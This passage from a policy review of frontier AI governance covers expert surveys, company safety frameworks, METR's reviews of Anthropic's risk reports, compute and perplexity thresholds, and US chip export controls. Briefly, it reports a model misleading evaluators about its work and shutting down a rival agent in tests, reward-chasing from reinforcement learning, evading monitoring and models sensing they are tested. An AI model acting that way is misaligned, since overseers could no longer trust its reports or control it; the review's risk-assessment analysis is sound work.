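*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) describes a later survey that also asked experts to choose combinations of measures. The leading measures had more than 60 per cent agreement in each of four risk areas and appeared in more than 40 per cent of the preferred combinations. These experts also stressed outside scrutiny, early evaluation and transparency, so the main themes were the same in both surveys. The lower figures may mean that support falls when people have to choose, but the two surveys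 asked different questions.

### What the policies are for

People can support the same practice for different ends. One person may want audits as a step towards licensing AI developers, while another may want them as a way to avoid licensing. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked about these larger ends in its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. It sent the survey to 229 people it thought knew about AI governance from a longtermist viewpoint, which gives great weight to humanity's distant future, and received 107 responses.

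The survey asked each person for a "theory of victory", meaning a high-level plan for managing the arrival of transformative AI so that the results are good and lasting. It also asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" but less specific than a single project. In global health, a comparable goal would be developing cheaper malaria vaccines. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, commissioned the survey, and Rethink Priorities justified it by saying that a lack of strategic clarity was holding the field back.

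The survey did little to create a public consensus. Rethink Priorities left the results out of its announcement and at first shared them only on request. It later opened the results folder to anyone with the link, but still expected readers to follow an information-sharing policy. The answers also became dated quickly, because Rethink Priorities collected them before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Governments soon took up ideas that had seemed politically unlikely, which could change people's views on which goals were worth funding. The 2026 poll at the Summit on Existential Security showed what kinds of work its guests wanted to expand, but not which policies they favoured.

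*Advanced AI governance*, a wide-ranging literature review, finds a "lack of internal and external clarity" about the field's research programmes. It sorts the literature into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies what actors could do about it, and work that recommends policies. The first group is better organised than the third. The review also suggests that people disagree over aims partly because they start with different assumptions about how soon advanced AI will arrive, who will build it and when governments will be able to act. Someone who expects a few companies to build it within three years will probably want rules for those companies, while someone who expects many developers over several decades may prefer to build up institutions.

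Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a two-round Delphi survey of European policymakers, researchers and non-governmental organisations to look for tensions over how AI governance should develop.

### Three kinds of open problem

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares AI companies' practices with those of established industries, which have long experience of managing dangerous technology. Its 29 authors work mainly at universities and research organisations. The paper follows the stages in international risk management standards, lists the unresolved problems at each stage, and gives each problem one of three labels. The table shows the number of problems under each label.

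| Stage | Task | No scientific consensus | Conflict with established risk management | Poor implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set the scope, the objectives and the limit of acceptable risk | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Identification | Find what could cause harm, and how | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Analysis | Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Evaluation | Compare the estimate with the limit and decide | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
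| Mitigation | Reduce the risk until it is acceptable | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | | 8 | 19 | 12 | 39 |

There is no scientific consensus on how much access outside assessors should have. Risk management standards call for independent review, but there is little agreement on how to review frontier AI or what the reviews should cover. Assessors who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks. Access to its training data or inner workings would help them, but could also expose trade secrets or make the model easier to steal. Assessors also need to keep their tests secret from developers, and researchers have barely begun to study how to protect both sides.

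Most AI companies set risk limits in a way that conflicts with established practice in safety engineering. Safety engineers usually define risk by the likelihood and severity of harm. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. These thresholds leave out other factors that affect risk. A model that can help design a virus is more dangerous if many people want to misuse it and suppliers of synthetic DNA don't check their customers.

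Most organisations do not systematically consider how people might misuse their systems, even though standards and guidance tell developers to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Researchers have published catalogues of risks that could help them do this.

The most common type of problem, accounting for 19 of the 39, is conflict with established risk management. This suggests that AI governance is unsettled partly because the field developed its own methods, not only because the science is new. Some respondents did not recognise enterprise risk management in 2023, which is consistent with this explanation. The eight problems that lack a scientific consensus are mostly about analysis, which includes testing.

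The counts are a rough guide, because each problem gets only one label and some labels are debatable. For example, Ziosi and colleagues label the question of which values a model should follow as poor implementation, although they describe fundamental disagreement about it among researchers. They also warn that an area may have a short list of problems because people understand it too poorly to identify them. Evaluation, the stage at which a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, has the fewest listed problems.

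### How far the practices have spread

Schuett and colleagues described a simple route from practice to law in which companies experiment, the best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down, and legislators adopt the standards. They expected these steps to overlap, and lawmakers have moved ahead of the standards bodies. Most risk management standards for AI still address systems built for a single purpose, but two sets of rules already cover frontier developers. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they meet the duties on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards.

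| Practice | Average rating in 2023 | Companies | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | The usual basis for choosing safeguards | Required | Developers must publish their approach |
| Third-party audits | 1.8 | Increasingly common, but access varies | Required under certain conditions | Developers must say how they use outside assessors |
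| Reporting safety incidents | 1.7 | Patchy where reporting is voluntary | Required | Required for critical incidents |
| Pausing after finding dangerous capabilities | 1.6 | Some frameworks say when to stop | More safeguards or no release if the risk is unacceptable | No general duty to pause |

The practices with the most support in 2023 are now widespread, at least on paper, but companies apply them differently. Under Meta's framework, crossing a threshold can lead the company to withhold a model or stop developing it, while under Anthropic's and OpenAI's, each successive threshold calls for stronger protections. In July 2025 two non-profits rated the companies' risk management, and Anthropic scored highest, with a C+ from the Future of Life Institute and 35 out of 100 from SaferAI, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). Three of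 Ziosi's co-authors work at SaferAI, so SaferAI's score and the list of open problems are not fully independent.

Companies can also weaken their frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. The third version, in 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. It introduced risk reports every three to six months and required senior leaders to approve major advances in capability. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker document for legal compliance, which contained nothing binding about its internal use of models. In a reply quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's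 chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's safety record, and Zvi reports that Amodei considers both changes necessary for flexibility.

The critics have a point about SB 53 in particular, because it makes companies follow their own frameworks and so is only as strict as those frameworks. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 and played a key role in passing it. But Calvin also criticised a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law, so even this limited legal adoption may not last.

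### How much risk is acceptable?

Neither the EU code nor SB 53 sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Under the EU code, each company should set its own criteria and add a safety margin in case a model improves after testing, the tests failed to reveal its full abilities, or someone gets around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out the margin. SB 53 requires developers to describe the thresholds they have chosen. In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, and manufacturers have to meet it.

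Many AI companies estimate marginal risk rather than total risk. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to some baseline, which might be the company's previous model, a competitor's model or the world before such models existed. If a company allows each new model to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times what it was at the start, although no single release looked alarming. Ziosi and colleagues describe this danger but call it a problem of poor implementation. That seems too generous, because companies that use different baselines have not agreed on what to implement.

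Companies also tend to judge each risk separately. Ten independent risks that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster add up to a risk of about 1 in 100, which might be unacceptable even if each risk alone is acceptable. Real risks are harder to add up, because some harms, such as discrimination, have no agreed measure and others depend on one another.

There is a reasonable case against setting a number now. Navaie argued that alignment researchers lack the failure statistics that make aviation's target meaningful, and Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that a risk score can give a false sense of precision. Radiation limits are a poor precedent because inspectors can measure a dose, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will escape human control. Companies probably prefer capability thresholds because evaluators can at least test a model's capabilities.

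### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some companies now justify their decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues note that safety cases work best for mature technology. Safety cases are less useful when risks are hard to define or model, and they cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of.

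Anthropic's August 2026 report on its own models has much the same form. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) reported that Anthropic raised the rating because Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about its work and shut down a competing AI agent in controlled tests.

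Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others are that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder kinds. Anthropic bases the claim about severe misalignment on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. These four arguments are not fully independent, because if the tests missed severe misalignment in the current models, similar tests could have missed it in the earlier ones.

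Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than their alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

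METR and Anthropic therefore agreed on the rating but not on how well the evidence supported it. This disagreement matters because capabilities are increasing. If the risk is low because models are well aligned, it could stay low as they become more capable, but if it is low because they are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating will soon be out of date. METR also found that Anthropic's models had improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two years, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

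Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, but it sent comments that led METR to make minor changes without altering its conclusions. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR then published an updated review that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

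Anthropic has since agreed to give METR more access. Six METR employees will see much the same information as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for user data, legal matters and details of model architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic will not be able to veto the results, but it can redact information in categories set beforehand. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of misalignment risks from the agents they use internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

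More access does not guarantee agreement. METR studied extensive private data before publishing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in November 2026. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves about some of the evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the exact speed-up was hard to estimate.

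Other experts cannot easily check who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see what kinds of evidence are missing but cannot weigh that evidence themselves.

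## Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The EU and California have both set one, though neither has quantified acceptable risk. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and US state laws use 10^26. Experts largely agree on why compute is convenient to regulate but disagree about where to set the threshold. By late 2026, leading AI companies were arguing over whether some other quantity would be a better guide.

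### Why compute is easy to govern

The standard case comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare compute with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, and name four properties that make it easier to govern:

- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a great deal of power.
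- It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, while anyone who obtains data, code or a trained model can copy it.
- It is quantifiable, so developers can report an amount and others can check it.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, the most advanced lithography machines and chip manufacture.

The last property matters most for restrictions on chip sales. Thresholds depend mainly on the third, because a law that applies above a certain number needs something that can be counted.

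All four properties concern how easily a government can observe or control compute, not how closely compute corresponds to danger. Sastry and colleagues connect compute to danger through a separate observation, that the general performance of AI models predictably improves with more compute. Most later objections to thresholds are about this claim.

Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) was an early source for the view that compute was more settled than the rest of AI governance. After talking to people in the field, Heim wrote that "there seems to be more of a consensus on what to do with compute". He described a shared goal of restricting less cautious actors' access to compute, and saw no clear consensus on intermediate goals elsewhere in AI governance. However, he said the agreement on compute did not extend to concrete policies. His impression came from a trial research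 project of about 300 hours, so it is weak evidence about the field in 2021. Disagreement about policies was still evident in the 2024 paper, on which Heim was also a lead author. Its 19 authors "vary significantly" in their views of which of its proposed policies, if any, would be desirable.

### The thresholds and what they require

The 10^26 figure entered American policy in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report larger training runs to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number in SB 53 later that year. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which Zvi's *AI #148* described as the state's own version of SB 53.

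| Law | Applies to | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models above about 10^23 FLOP that can generate text, images or video (a guideline, not part of the Act) | Keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
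| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents |
| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, with annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours |

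The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but its developer can contest this. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. SB 53 has no comparable way to cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate which side of a line it falls on. The usual approximation is:

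training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, training takes two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half the American one. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to take a model of this size over the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

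The formula covers only the main stage of training, called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Both the EU and California also count later stages such as fine-tuning, so a developer near a threshold has to add the compute from those stages. Neither counts the compute used to run the finished model.

### Better algorithms

The most serious objection to compute thresholds is that the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model every year. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which puts its estimated training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B and below even the EU threshold, yet DeepSeek reported that V3 beat the Llama model on most benchmarks.

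On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss strong models. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, noted that McCandlish's figure reportedly includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

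Under California's SB 53, if Anthropic has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations, it counts as a frontier developer and needs a safety framework. But the law requires a transparency report only for each new model above that threshold, so a developer could release a stronger, more efficiently trained model without having to publish a report.

In its November review of Anthropic, METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the reason for the company's faster progress, AP reported. Regulators watching only the size of training runs would have missed the acceleration.

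McCandlish's disclosure was about most models, however, and the exceptions could be important. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might still be above 10^26. A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10^27, which could be consistent with McCandlish's disclosure. If the most dangerous abilities still appear first in the largest models, the American threshold may cover those models when they first appear and miss only later models that reach the same level with less compute.

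### Distillation and compute at use

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The new model gains abilities developed with someone else's compute, so its own compute total can be misleadingly low. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. Distillation is only part of that advantage, which also comes from published research, theft and copying proven techniques.

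Legislators have tried to account for compute used outside a model's own training run. The AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed expressly covered some models distilled from frontier models. Such rules work best when one company owns both the original model and the distilled one, because a company that distils a competitor's model through its public service may not know how much compute went into the original.

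A developer can also improve results by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws assumed more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning instead. His description fits 2023 to late 2025 well. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, figures that OpenAI has since published show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Pretraining then improved rapidly in 2026, so it still matters.

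Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go further and propose regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, as American law does with banks and insurers. They argue that a system's abilities and risks increasingly come from the software around a model and the compute used to run it, so any threshold based on a model's characteristics may soon be out of date. Their approach avoids arguments about whether a particular model is covered. But the law would still have to say which companies are large enough, and a small company with an unusually efficient method could fall below that threshold too.

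### A first filter that lawmakers can revise

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. They mainly reply that compute should only identify which models deserve a closer look, and that the choice of safeguards should then depend on tests of the model. Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for this use in 2024. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The estimate is also easy to obtain, and a threshold exempts the great majority of developers without any investigation.

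The reply is convincing about false alarms, because a harmless model that crosses the threshold only causes its developer some unnecessary testing and reporting. It is less convincing about dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody examines them more closely. The Commission's power to designate such models helps if it learns about them. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that specialised models can be dangerous with little compute. Biden's order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but none of the three laws has an equivalent.

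Lawmakers can also change the thresholds, and Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing them periodically. The Commission can change the EU threshold by a delegated act, which is quicker than new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them. These reviews may need to be frequent. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and less than 10^25 soon afterwards.

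Revising a threshold also requires agreement on whether to raise or lower it. Raising it would exclude some of the ordinary models that cross a fixed threshold as budgets grow, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they allow models trained with less compute to have dangerous abilities. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, but has wanted a lower threshold since June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposal for federal rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The criteria would be open to review at least once a year and would eventually be replaced by thresholds based on capabilities. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than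 most developers, because he believes it trains models more efficiently.

Sacks objected that a cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs could burden smaller developers and so favour the best-funded ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's proposal would largely address his objection if a final bill keeps them. They also bring the proposal close to the approach of Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want compute to be one of several signs that a developer is worth regulating.

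### Perplexity as another yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different number. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers use perplexity to agree on limits to how capable their models may become before safety research catches up. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss:

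log-perplexity = average of −ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and a lower perplexity is better. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The average of −ln(*p*) is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model's overall uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely options.

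GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. Seemingly small improvements in prediction have therefore accompanied very large changes in what models can do. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

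He wants the industry to set a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to say what developers must achieve before anyone crosses it, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports the idea, also using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity has an advantage over counting operations because a developer can't escape a perplexity limit by becoming more efficient. A better pretraining algorithm lowers perplexity even if the compute stays the same. For this reason, a METR employee, speaking personally, thought perplexity was much better than compute alone.

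Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss. His main objection is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a model's ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

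| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Loss also failed to track capability across three versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The comparison is persuasive because most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining.

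Kaplan's second objection is that developers who face a limit on pretraining may put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. IT之家's report on Kaplan's article gives Anthropic's automated misalignment scores for four recent models, which fall from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger pretrained models are better behaved, a limit that favours small models with heavy reinforcement learning could produce worse-behaved models. But Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of being tested makes these scores harder to interpret.

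The third objection is that developers could manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, such as an unusual way of dividing text into tokens.

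Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, still support a limit. They think it would gain time, and that developers could add rules for reinforcement learning later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit ended or someone broke it. So they would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms.

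Kaplan prefers to combine benchmark scores taken after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and auditors based inside companies. This covers more of what makes a model dangerous, but it brings back the problems of capability testing, including models recognizing that they are being tested and benchmarks becoming outdated. Pachocki wants a measure that has lasted since GPT-2 partly because benchmarks become outdated.

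Limiting the compute that companies use to make models more capable would be another way to slow progress, but it would require defining which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that errs on the side of counting too much, because companies would have an incentive to relabel their work.

The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests, since both want to pace development and would use several measurements. But they measure loss on different data and in different units, so nobody can yet apply one loss limit to both. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared dataset. Until then, a regulator can compare two companies' training runs by FLOP but not by perplexity.

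## Export controls on AI chips

Export controls apply at an earlier stage than compute thresholds, to the chips themselves rather than the amount of arithmetic that goes into a model. They require a licence to sell or supply certain chips, chipmaking equipment or computing services abroad. The US government has used them to limit China's access to AI chips since 2022. The basic system has survived a change of president, but officials have repeatedly changed which chips China may buy. Supporters also want the controls for several reasons that sometimes imply opposite policies.

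### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods that need an export licence. AI chips have their own entry, which defines them by performance and not by name. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

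TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

The factor of 2 in the TPP formula counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Including the length of the numbers prevents a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. A chip is in the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

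Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of recent disputes, can do about 990 trillion multiply-and-add operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 990 × 8, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Its processor has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4, also more than three times the density limit. The density limit matters more for smaller chips, because a buyer could wire together three chips with a TPP of 1,600 to match one chip at the 4,800 limit. It still covers such a chip if the chip's area is less than about 270 square millimetres.

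Officials then decide whether to grant the seller a licence based on where the chip is going, where the buyer has its headquarters and what the buyer plans to do with it. They may presume approval, presume denial, or review the application case by case with no presumption. The rules are strictest for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The headquarters test stops a Chinese company from ordering chips through an office in another country. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Without this provision, they would miss most of the market, because Nvidia's main manufacturer is in Taiwan.

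Enforcement depends heavily on sellers, who must classify their chips and check their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" of a forbidden use includes awareness that it is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid responsibility by not asking questions. BIS can put offenders on its Entity List, which restricts what they can buy from American suppliers, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Paperwork shows little about where a chip goes after its first sale, so some legislators want chips to report their location.

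### Changes from 2022 to early 2026

A new rule can change the instrument (the kind of control), its scope (the chips, countries and buyers it covers) or its aim. The table classifies the main changes. The entries on aims are partly judgement, because officials usually describe any change as good for national security.

| Date | Change | What it altered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence required to send the fastest AI chips to China | Created the instrument |
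| October 2023 | Density test, more countries, headquarters test | Scope |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence, country caps and a control on models | Instrument, scope and aim |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Reversed the January changes in practice |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for sales of H200-class chips to China | Scope and aim |
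| November 2026 | Licence required for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Instrument and scope |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the first rule by citing China's use of advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Most licence applications faced a presumption of denial. The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its leading chip, the H100, but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies could buy it without a licence, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model.

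A year later, BIS issued a second rule, also called *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the data-exchange criterion, which brought the H800 under control, and added the density test and a lower tier of restricted chips. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to obtain chips through them. BIS would presume approval for most of these countries unless the buyer was headquartered in an embargoed country. The aim was still to slow China's military modernisation. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2, so the H20 fell just outside it.

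In its last days, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule required a licence for advanced chips everywhere in the world, but exempted 18 close partners and capped how much most other countries could buy. It also exempted small orders, up to a total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H200s. Large cloud companies could get a single authorisation to build data centres abroad if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

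The AI Diffusion Rule also restricted exports of some AI models, which no earlier chip rule had done. It covered the weights (the learned parameters) of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold that California later used in SB 53. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes the stated goal as keeping advanced models away from "malicious actors" while giving trustworthy foreign buyers access. This aim was broader than slowing one country's military, because it meant deciding how much AI infrastructure each part of the world could have.

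The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with most of it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule but left the older controls on China in place. BIS formally repealed the rule, including its control on model weights, only in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

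Policy on sales to China was even less stable. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip there, and in July it said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much faster H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra (2026).

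The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect. Applications to sell China chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second now get case-by-case review if the seller meets certain conditions. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of the chips, American customers must not face delays, and the total sent to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.

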